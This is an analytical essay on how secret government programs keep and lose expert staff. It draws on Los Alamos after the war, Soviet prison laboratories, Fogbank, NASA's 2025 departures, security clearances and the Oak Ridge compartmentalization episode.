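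Bradbury's other large project was less popular. In the summer of 1946 the laboratory supplied the bombs and technical direction for Operation Crossroads, a test of nuclear weapons against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Many scientists thought they would learn little from it, and the laboratory had to offer extra pay to staff it. The tests occupied about 150 people, an eighth of the staff, for almost nine months, and nearly stopped development in the ordnance division. But they gave the laboratory a goal when it had few others, and they proved that it could still produce working weapons after most of its senior people had left.

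### Paying for the journey home

Since the war the laboratory had paid for any departing employee's journey home. Undecided employees could therefore wait for a better offer at no cost. By the spring of 1946 this indecision was damaging morale, and managers could not plan without knowing who would stay. In May Bradbury announced that payments would stop in September, except in special cases.

Truslow and Smith report that the deadline worked exactly as expected. Undecided people chose to go or stay, and those who stayed "were, by that act, committed" to the laboratory's success. It is plausible that the deadline made people choose, because waiting had become expensive. The claim about commitment is too strong, because leaving cost more after September and some people may have stayed for that reason. Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act in August, which put atomic energy under a civilian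 commission and removed much of the doubt about the laboratory's future. Nobody can say how much of the new stability came from the deadline and how much from the law.

The policy was also hard on some of the people the laboratory needed most. Machinists had already lost income when their working week fell from 54 hours to 48, and a later raise only partly made up for it. In May 1946, those whose families lived elsewhere also lost a $100 monthly payment. Limited housing kept the machine shops from hiring more people, and they sent about a fifth of their plastic and metal orders to West Coast shops, where work took longer.

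Truslow and Smith found several motives among the scientists who turned down higher salaries: interesting work, a belief that the country needed it, loyalty to the place where many had started their careers, and the beautiful surroundings. In November 1946 Bradbury wrote that many technical staff had stayed because they and their families preferred Los Alamos to a city. The isolation that had driven others away suited them. Surveys of a laboratory's current staff miss this effect because people who dislike the place have already left.

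### The nuclear weapons complex today

The American weapons laboratories and factories now recruit in peacetime, for a mission that Congress is unlikely to end. GAO's 2024 study found that their contractors generally met their staffing plans from 2018 to 2022. The six sites that track total staff had between 93 and 106 percent of the planned number every year. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because the contractors write the plans themselves and can change them during the year as funding and needs change. Managers still had trouble filling some science and engineering posts.

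Attrition was close to government rates except in 2022:

| Fiscal year | Range across six contractor sites | Energy Department | Whole federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5–11.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 5.9–10.9% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 5.4–6.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 5.6–10.4% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.0–12.4% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3–8.2% | 7.4% | 6.5% |

The rise in 2021 and 2022 came when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. Retirements made up between a quarter and more than half of all departures, depending on the site. The figures do not include the large number of departures from federal agencies in 2025, and they do not show whether the people who left were easy to replace.

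Managers at all six contractors told GAO that limits on pay and benefits made it harder to compete for staff. One said their contractor could match private firms on base salary but not on bonuses and stock options. Others mentioned remote sites, expensive housing, local crime and schools, and classified work that staff cannot do from home. Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of job offers. Some declined because hiring had taken too long.

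Most of this evidence comes from managers, who need the government's approval to raise pay and so have a reason to emphasize pay. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did not collect the contractors' exit surveys, which could have been used to check the managers' accounts. GAO's recommendation on gathering better information was still open in April 2025, although the NNSA had by then created a template for consistent workforce data. Location also remained a concern. *NNSA could improve workforce retention through commuter reimbursement, GAO says* (Rorie, 2025) reported that GAO thought paying contractor employees' commuting costs could help to recruit and keep them.

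Attrition among the agency's own 1,800 federal employees, who oversee the contractors, was above the government-wide rate in eight of the ten years from 2013 to 2022, according to GAO's *Actions to Recruit and Retain Federal Staff Could Be Improved* (2024). In 2022 it reached 11.2 percent, compared with 10.5 percent across the government. These rates include transfers to other agencies, so they cannot be compared with the contractor table. About 1,700 people left over the decade, half of them to retire. Resignations and other voluntary departures rose from 55 in 2018 to 126 in 2022.

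Heavy workloads were a common complaint. In exit surveys, some employees wrote that there were too few people to do the job and that they had little time for life outside work. Officials in more than half of the agency's 23 offices also said that workload or staffing made it hard to keep people. Each departure adds to the work of those who remain, which can lead more of them to leave. Agency studies had found that the agency needed more people, but its planned request for 2026 was still about 200 positions short, partly because the White House and the Energy Department limited its budget requests. Congress had also capped the number of staff for much of the decade.

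The agency paid $3.6 million in recruitment, relocation and retention incentives over the ten years, or roughly $200 per employee per year. More than a fifth went to the field office at Los Alamos, where the remote location still made hiring difficult. GAO found that the agency had not regularly checked whether its efforts worked, so nobody knows whether the incentives changed anyone's decision.

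### Drafted scientists

A state can also keep specialists by making it illegal or dangerous to leave. A mild example is the Special Engineer Detachment at Los Alamos, an Army unit of technically trained soldiers. About 1,600 of them were working there when the war ended. The Army could order them to stay, and they had to live in barracks, which many found hard.

Truslow and Smith judged that the soldiers at Los Alamos had worked successfully and diligently during the war. After the surrender, most of them became completely indifferent to the laboratory, although they were under the same orders and doing the same sort of work. Their orders had kept them there, but the war had motivated much of their effort.

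The laboratory then offered civilian jobs to soldiers who had done well and asked the Army to discharge them early if they promised to stay at least six months. Many accepted. In the machine shops, which had employed as many as 120 soldiers, about 30 came back as civilians. Some of the rest had always meant to return to college or to earlier jobs, so the low number partly reflects the end of the war. But an employer that relies on conscripts cannot tell how many would choose to work there until they are free to leave.

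Draft law also affected civilians. Men of military age could avoid call-up if the laboratory certified their work as essential, but they risked losing that protection if they resigned. Bradbury told his staff that he would certify only people who were needed, and admitted that the system was unfair.

### Soviet prison laboratories and closed cities

From the 1930s the Soviet secret police ran prison design bureaus, known as *sharashki*, in which arrested engineers worked on military technology. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, was arrested in 1937 and led a team of prisoners that designed the bomber later called the Tu-2. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev was arrested in 1938 and sent to a gold-mining camp in the Far East before the authorities moved him to Tupolev's bureau. After the war Korolev led the program that launched the first satellite.

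So governments can obtain skilled engineering through compulsion. Compulsion worked best when supervisors could easily judge the result, such as whether an aircraft met its specifications. The prisoners also had strong motives besides fear. Germany had invaded their country, many of them loved the work, and a good design could bring better food or release. Their successes therefore do not show how much they would have achieved out of fear alone. The police also shot many other engineers or worked them to death, a loss that the list of successful designs does not include.

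Scientists on the Soviet bomb project were mostly free employees, but those in closed towns such as Arzamas-16, the main weapons design center, needed permission to leave. The state compensated them with scarce goods, good housing and equipment, and gave the project's leaders prizes and honors after the first successful test. It offered many of the same things that Bradbury did, even though it could forbid people to leave.

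The physicist Andrei Sakharov turned down two invitations to work on nuclear weapons before the government assigned him to the hydrogen bomb in 1948. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, but that the energy he brought to the task was his own. He believed the Soviet Union needed the weapon to balance American power. The government could put Sakharov on the project but could not order him to have the ideas that made him valuable, and a supervisor who knows less than a researcher cannot tell whether the researcher is holding back.

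Pyotr Kapitsa's career shows the limits of compulsion even more clearly, because the Soviet state could keep him in the country but could not make him work on the bomb under Beria. Kapitsa ran a laboratory at Cambridge, and in 1934 the Soviet authorities refused to let him return there after a visit home. To get him to resume his experiments, they had to buy his Cambridge equipment and build him an institute in Moscow, where he discovered the superfluidity of helium, its ability to flow without friction. In 1945 he joined the committee that ran the bomb project, fell out with Beria and asked Stalin to let him resign. He lost his institute the next year.

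### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

Recent reports describe a milder form of control in China. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain them as bargaining chips. People who traveled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings on their return. Soon afterward *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely abroad and that its parent company was holding passports.

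Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits cover or how strictly officials enforce them. The limits also differ from Soviet practice because Chinese researchers can still change employers within a large and competitive domestic industry, so a company that treats them badly can lose them to a rival. Travel limits make it harder for them to join foreign laboratories or share what they know at conferences abroad. The limits may also discourage Chinese researchers who already live abroad from going home, since they could lose the freedom to leave again. China has spent years trying to persuade these researchers to return.

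## What is lost when experienced people leave

An attrition rate counts every departure equally, so it does not show how much a departing specialist knew that nobody else in the program did, or whether anyone had written it down.

### Documented and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, such as drawings, computer code and test data, so they can store it, copy it and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, such as how to ride a bicycle. In a weapons laboratory, it might be a designer's sense of which computer result to distrust. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this distinction from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons designers.

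Some skills are tacit only because nobody recorded them, and a program can save those by interviewing people before they leave. People can learn others only by working with an expert, so the expert and the successor have to overlap, often for years.

Headcount does not measure the loss of experience. If a designer with 30 years' experience retires and the program hires a graduate a week later, its headcount is the same as before.

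### The "uninvention" of nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a country could partly lose the ability to design nuclear weapons even if it kept every document. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who resumed it would have to reinvent much of the craft. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so fewer and fewer designers would have followed a weapon from initial design to test explosion. Their successors would still have to judge whether changes in aging warheads mattered.

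In interviews, nuclear weapons designers explained that computer programs only approximated what happens in a nuclear explosion, and that learning when to trust a program took years of work beside experienced colleagues. Writing in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Manhattan Project physicists first thought the hard part would be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

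The spread of the bomb supports the argument less than it seems to. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Yet the Soviet Union took four years after August 1945 to test a bomb, and Britain took more than five after deciding to build one, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. However, both countries spent much of that time building reactors and producing plutonium, with smaller budgets and war-damaged economies.

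The main objection is that rebuilding is always easier than inventing. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible and would have published physics and far better computers. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how far outsiders could get. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, it chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a plausible design for an implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two wartime types.

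The Livermore experiment shows that a few capable people can recover the basic design. It did not test whether they could manufacture the weapon, or judge the condition of a modern warhead without exploding one. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a bomb program also needs fissile material, factories and money, so lost skill is only one obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves called uninvention a "qualified" claim. The claim is most convincing as a prediction that restarting would be slow and full of surprises.

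### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons complex accidentally tested that prediction with a secret material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the production buildings in the 1990s. In 2000 the NNSA began a program to extend the life of the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained at the Y-12 factory in Tennessee.

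The agency saw the risk and planned three precautions. It would open a new production facility by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. It would practice in the pilot plant while it waited, and it would develop a substitute material.

The new facility opened about a year late. Its schedule had no slack, and the agency and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead program could not settle the dispute because someone else oversaw the construction project. The agency also ran out of money for the pilot plant in 2003, after moving funds to other warheads, and did not fund further work there until 2004. It shelved the substitute at the outset because the Navy wanted a material with a record in nuclear tests, and because officials were confident they could make Fogbank again. In its review of an earlier warhead, the agency had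 warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. It started an emergency effort called "Code Blue," which gave Fogbank priority across the laboratories and factories, but it still completed the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The Navy's plan to start replacing its old warheads slipped from April 2008 to April 2009.

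GAO put the cost at $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to revive the substitute. The other $24 million kept the Texas assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice while they had no warheads to assemble.

The cause was an impurity in one of the original ingredients, according to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes. The process depended on the impurity, but the workers of the 1980s had not known this, and the modern purification step removed it.

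Asking retired workers for the recipe would not have been enough to solve the engineers' problem. Continuous production would have protected the agency better, because staff who changed one step at a time would have seen which change spoiled the material. To preserve a process like this, a program has to keep running it as well as retain its experienced staff.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of the weapons program, argued that GAO had documented bad management rather than missing expertise. Its *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's statement that it had solved the production problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly argued that the agency only had to give Fogbank some priority. Both groups opposed plans for new warheads, which supporters had defended partly by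 pointing to lost skills.

GAO's findings partly support them, since the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the facility was. But with its old staff and plant, the agency would not have needed two years to relearn the process. The loss of knowledge created the problem, and poor management made it slower and more expensive to solve.

### How ordinary attrition can do great harm

An average attrition rate can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people loses 65 in a year, a rate of 6.5 percent, the same as the whole federal government's in 2023. One group of 12 makes a component that nobody else can make. If departures were spread evenly, that group would lose about one person. If eight of the 65 came from the group, it would lose two-thirds of its members, and the laboratory's rate would still be 6.5 percent.

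Now suppose that each remaining expert can train one newcomer at a time, that training takes three years and that nobody else leaves. The number of experts can then double every three years until the group is back to 12:

| Experts left | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

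The numbers are invented, but they show that the last few departures do the most damage. Losing eight of the 12 experts sets the laboratory back six years, and losing three more sets it back another six. If the last expert leaves too, hiring more newcomers does not help because nobody can teach them, and the laboratory has to rediscover the process, as the NNSA did with Fogbank.

### NASA after the departures of 2025

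In 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation, which put those who accepted on paid leave until an agreed departure date. About 870 NASA employees accepted in the first round and about 3,000 in the second, according to Space.com's *NASA losing nearly 4,000 employees to Trump administration's 'deferred resignation' program*. That July, NASA projected that these departures and about 500 more from normal attrition would reduce its staff from over 18,000 to about 14,000 by January 2026, as FLYING's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA* reported. NASA employees warned in an open letter that the people leaving were taking irreplaceable knowledge with them.

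The way the government made the cuts increased that risk. Managers who choose whom to lay off can protect a critical team, but under this program employees mostly decided for themselves whether to leave. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, concluded in *2025 Workforce losses at every NASA center* that NASA had approved the resignations "seemingly without consideration of skills." Paid leave also took people off the job during months when they could have trained successors. At Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, by contrast, most division leaders handed over to experienced colleagues before they left.

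The actual loss was close to the projection. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an audit of the agency's 36 largest projects, found that more than 4,000 civil servants, about 22 percent, had left by January 2026. Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which manages nine of the projects, lost 34 percent of its civil servants, while Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama lost 17 percent. The program for the Space Launch System, NASA's moon rocket, lost almost 20 percent, and the program for the Orion crew capsule about 10 percent.

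The White House had proposed canceling 19 of the 36 projects, but Congress kept NASA's 2026 budget close to the previous year's. NASA therefore had money for work it no longer had enough people to do. DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, lost management and engineering leaders and could not replace them in 2025. It met its milestones by cutting back work meant to reduce technical risk, and restored its staffing when the 2026 money arrived.

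The measured effects are smaller than these losses suggest. Twenty-five of the 36 projects reported being affected, and most of those gave the remaining staff more work. Only two of the 18 projects then in development reported delays during the year, totaling two months. Three reported cost overruns totaling $501.4 million, more than half of it from Orion, which already had a history of overruns. In April 2026, NASA flew four astronauts around the moon on Artemis II.

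These results are reassuring about the first year, but schedules are a slow and incomplete measure. DAVINCI kept to its schedule by doing less to reduce risk, so its loss would not appear in a count of delays. NASA's personnel officials told GAO that the full impact had yet to appear. An earlier staff shortage shows how large that impact could become. Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, launched in 2023, a year late, partly because critical posts were understaffed. Its development costs rose by about $132 million, and the problems delayed another mission, to Venus, by at least three years.

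In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to rebuild its own engineering expertise and rely less on contractors. NASA resumed hiring, and in March it announced a recruitment program called NASA Force. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* reported that recruits would serve two-year terms, which NASA could make permanent. Two years is a short time to learn a specialty from a colleague, so keeping the recruits permanently matters more than the first round of hiring. The White House has also asked Congress to cut NASA's 2027 budget by 23 percent. Working conditions for experienced staff were still getting worse in September, when *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026) reported employees' complaints that sudden relocations had left them without vital equipment and staff.

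### The Energy Department

The department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of nuclear weapons sites. Contractors do most of the cleanup, and federal staff check their work. The office lost 409 people in fiscal 2025, 312 of them through deferred resignation, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Of the 409, 180 worked in jobs that the office considers mission-critical. It ended the year with 856 staff, compared with 1,272 two years earlier, and about 45 percent of its posts were vacant. The losses in three critical occupations were:

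| Occupation | Left in 2025 | Remaining | Posts vacant | Remaining staff who can retire by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering | 69 | 174 | 51% | 31% |
| Nuclear engineering | 14 | 19 | 55% | 42% |
| General physical science | 55 | 117 | 30% | 35% |

Nuclear engineering lost the fewest people but is in the weakest position. The 14 who left were a small share of the office's staff but about two-fifths of its nuclear engineers. If the eight who can retire by 2030 do so, only 11 of the current nuclear engineers will remain to train new ones.

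Some sites had more severe losses. NOTUS reported that the Savannah River site in South Carolina had lost nearly half its federal cleanup staff. All four facility-oversight jobs were vacant at the country's only deep underground repository for certain kinds of nuclear waste, near Carlsbad, New Mexico.

In 2024, when 17 percent of the office's posts were vacant, GAO reported that understaffing and poor workforce management had already caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. It based this on the department's assessments. The 2026 update counts staff but does not measure whether accidents have increased since. The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, fewer than half the number it had lost. It was also reassessing how many staff it needed, and a lower estimate would reduce the vacancy rate even if no engineers were added. The Federation of American Scientists'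 *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (July 2026) found that the wider department's activity had begun to recover but that it still needed more targeted hiring.

The NNSA had been rebuilding its federal staff, which reached 1,991 early in fiscal 2025. GAO reported in October 2026 that the number had since fallen by 236, or 11.9 percent, while the agency's workload was the largest since the Cold War. The agency had also halted its workforce planning. Citing GAO's figures, Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026) reports that the agency hired only 35 people while 256 left, even though it was exempt from the federal hiring freeze. One field office lost 40 percent of the staff who oversee nuclear security.

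GAO found that the agency had cut back its checks on the security of nuclear material because it had fewer staff (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). The finding is not evidence of a theft or a breach, but an agency that checks less often is less likely to find out if security has worsened.

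## Security clearances and compartments

A secret government program usually takes longer than a private company to replace a departing specialist, because recruits cannot do classified work until they have a security clearance, the official permission granted after a background investigation. Even then they may see only part of the program, because compartmentalization limits each worker to the secrets needed for their own task.

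Security clearances mainly hurt recruitment, because they restrict who can join a program and make applicants wait. The main harm from compartments is to safety, since fewer people know enough to notice a mistake. A plant's workers can be loyal and thoroughly investigated and still not know that their work could kill them.

### Getting a clearance

To get a U.S. security clearance, a person must be sponsored by an agency or contractor for a particular job. Individuals cannot apply on their own, and with rare exceptions they must be U.S. citizens. The candidate first completes a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign relatives, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records, and for a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them. A government adjudicator then decides whether to grant the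 clearance. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear weapons information, Q and L, which are roughly equivalent to Top Secret and Secret.

Adjudicators work from 13 guidelines. Debt, drug use, heavy drinking, crime, careless handling of secrets and dishonesty on the questionnaire can all count against a candidate. Few of these automatically disqualify someone, because adjudicators must consider the whole person, including how long ago the problem occurred and whether it is likely to recur. Someone who smoked marijuana as a student and admits it may well get a clearance, but a 2008 law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. The foreign influence guideline is often the most awkward for scientists. Parents or property in another country can be grounds for refusal even if the candidate has done nothing wrong, because that country's government might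 use them to apply pressure. Many AI researchers would face this problem.

Federal reports describe rapid progress on waiting times. In *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026), the government announced that the average Top Secret-level investigation had fallen from 157 days to 60, and the average Secret-level one from 68 to 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and candidates also have to wait for adjudication. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported longer averages in 2026 that take in the slow cases too:

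| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, fastest 90% of cases | 60 days | 40 days |
| Investigation, all cases | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication, all cases | 126 days | 117 days |

If the first two rows describe the same cases, the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations took about 430 days on average, since 90 percent of 60 plus 10 percent of 430 is 97. Candidates who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives probably account for much of that tenth, because their histories are harder to check. An average that leaves out the slowest tenth is therefore a poor guide to how long a physics laboratory will wait for its recruits.

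The government has begun to count every case, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026), but its older figures may be unreliable in other ways. *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a post by Jones on a job board's blog, reports a December 2025 GAO finding that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it analyzed were inaccurate. GAO also found that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that average times for a first Top Secret clearance had grown from 2022 to 2025.

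Delays like these slow an agency that is trying to rebuild. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that in September 2026 about 250 prospective employees of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost staff the year before, were waiting for clearance. The best candidates are likely to have other offers, so an agency probably loses more good recruits to the wait than to outright refusals.

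Clearance was slow during the Manhattan Project too. Hawkins describes the procedure at Los Alamos as cumbersome, especially in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory began supplementing it with a system in which staff vouched for one another's loyalty.

Groves was willing to take risks to get the people he needed. The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, reports that Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project." Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Such an agency would be blamed for clearing a spy but not for delaying the bomb by excluding a scientist, whereas Groves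 had to answer for both. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, long after the bomb was finished.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's colloquium

The Manhattan Project's regulations applied the need-to-know rule strictly. Staff were to work in small teams and not discuss or inspect other teams' work. The Army applied the same principle to its factories. It divided up the plans so that few people could see the whole design, and told managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

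Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." He also thought it made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting." The project existed to produce a bomb, and he did not want scientists spending time on questions that merely interested them.

Oppenheimer's staff viewed efficiency differently. Many had already done war research under compartments and vigorously opposed them. Hawkins explains that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work together to solve problems that nobody could foresee until the work was well under way. Groves's rule required somebody to decide in advance who needed to know what, which nobody at Los Alamos could do.

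The Army allowed free discussion inside the Los Alamos fence. Oppenheimer took charge of security policy, which kept the Army from controlling what scientists told each other. In March 1943 he warned his planning committee that if they mishandled secrecy, the Army would clamp down and "a lot of us will leave," according to notes later published by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The clearest break with Army practice was a weekly colloquium, open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Regular attendees got a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins admits that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and that it appeared to be the laboratory's greatest security risk. It was meant to give the staff a sense of common effort and responsibility. Speakers sometimes left out exact figures or details of military rather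 than scientific interest. Machinists and clerks could not attend, so the laboratory's scientists were still compartmented from most of its other workers.

Nobody can measure the effect of openness at Los Alamos, because no comparable laboratory did the same work under Groves's compartmentalization rule. The openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when tests showed that a gun-type bomb would not work with reactor-produced plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and his scientists could change tasks quickly because they already knew the problem.

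The laboratory's dealings with other sites, where Groves's rule still applied, are better evidence of the harm compartments did. Los Alamos learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, partly by accident. Its leaders could not get reliable estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive and complained that they could not plan their research. When Groves asked Manley for a list of questions about the Oak Ridge plants, Manley sent one but pointed out that nobody could think of all the relevant questions. He wanted someone from the laboratory to keep in regular contact with Oak Ridge.

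Some scientists thought the damage was much greater. Edward Condon, a senior physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, comparing the security policy to working "with three hands tied behind your back." Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that without compartments the United States could have had uranium bombs 18 months earlier. Szilard was a long-standing critic of Army control, and his figure is a guess. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, conceded that the officers had been right to be strict but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

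### The uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

Most workers at Oak Ridge didn't know they were separating uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Officials gave employees of the electromagnetic separation plant a plausible but false explanation of what it made. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006), a chemist who worked there recalls that staff had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment.

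In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who had been a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, recalled many years later that the laboratory kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the proportion of uranium-235, and the staff there kept getting it wrong. By his account, the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of green liquid, uranium dissolved in water, and asked if they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

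The danger came from water, which slows the neutrons released by splitting atoms and makes them much better at splitting further uranium-235 atoms. A bare metal sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. The reaction would not cause an atomic explosion, but its burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby. Army officers thought the plant was safe because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much in one place. Feynman says they did not know about the effect of water.

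Los Alamos scientists knew the physics behind the hazard, but the Army treated it as a bomb secret and did not share it with the people designing the plant. Secrecy created the hazard by separating the people who understood the physics from the people who handled the material, and it also made the hazard hard to discover. Segrè found it by chance while working on a different problem, on a visit the Army had tried to prevent.

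Oppenheimer ordered a survey of the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found more problems, including many boxes of uranium stored on both sides of the same wall. The plant could fix the problems simply by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

Before Feynman met the plant's engineers, a lieutenant passed on a colonel's order to tell them what to do but not why. Feynman replied that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand. As Oppenheimer had told him to do if he met resistance, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant unless its staff had a full explanation. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

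The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman later reviewed the drawings, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had stumbled on a flaw. They could find it because they had learned what to look for, which a list of rules would not have taught them.

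Feynman was a practiced storyteller and the hero of this story, so its dialogue and neat timing deserve some doubt. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Los Alamos sent him to Oak Ridge to help with safety, and the story's physics is correct.

Feynman thought secrecy slowed people down. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. With special permission from the security office, he told them. They began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and it solved nine in the next three months. Learning the purpose of the work was probably not the only cause. Feynman's predecessor had neglected the group, and the soldiers also learned to run several problems at once.

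### What secrecy protected

Project leaders used compartments because they feared that Germany might speed up its own atomic research if it learned of the American effort, and because they wanted the bomb to be a surprise. Investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage during the war, but none by Germany or Japan. This is weak evidence that secrecy kept the Axis out, because the same investigators did not discover the Soviet spies at Los Alamos until after the war.

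The most damaging of those spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. Fuchs was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he came to Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British scientists who joined the project. He worked on the theory of implosion, and as a staff scientist he could attend the colloquium. In June 1945 he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb, including its core, the surrounding layers, the arrangement of explosives and the plan for the first test. He gave the courier more in September. Soviet scientists based their first bomb on this design, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two.

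The clearance process failed before the laboratory's openness did, because British officials vouched for Fuchs and the Americans accepted their word without investigating him themselves. His colleagues noticed nothing, including Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory and once borrowed the car Fuchs used to carry secrets to Santa Fe, so the laboratory's own system of vouching would probably not have caught him either.

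Stricter compartments would have reduced the damage, but nobody knows by how much, because Fuchs needed much of what he betrayed for his own work. David Greenglass, a soldier who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union. He was not admitted to the colloquium, and he passed on crude sketches of the molds for the explosives. The difference between what the two men gave away supports Groves's view that people cannot betray what they do not know. But Greenglass understood far less physics than Fuchs, and would have had trouble describing the bomb even if he had heard every lecture.

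Oppenheimer's policy made it easier to solve unexpected problems and keep independent-minded scientists, while Groves's limited what one traitor could give away. The Oak Ridge case suggests that compartment rules can include an exception for safety information with very little loss of security. The staff there needed to know that water made their material far more dangerous, but they could work safely without knowing how to build a bomb.

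### After the Wen Ho Lee case

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who wrote weapons software. The FBI suspected him of giving China information about an American warhead but never proved it. The affair nonetheless changed working life at all the weapons laboratories. That April the Energy Department shut down their classified computers for about two weeks of security work. Congress restricted visits by citizens of countries on a sensitive list, including China, India and Russia, and ordered polygraph tests for staff with access to the most secret programs.

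A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, sweating and changes in the heart and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to the relevant questions. Lee's case showed how uncertain the reading can be. An examiner working for the Energy Department concluded in December 1998 that Lee was telling the truth. The FBI disputed that reading, gave Lee another test in February 1999 and concluded that he had failed.

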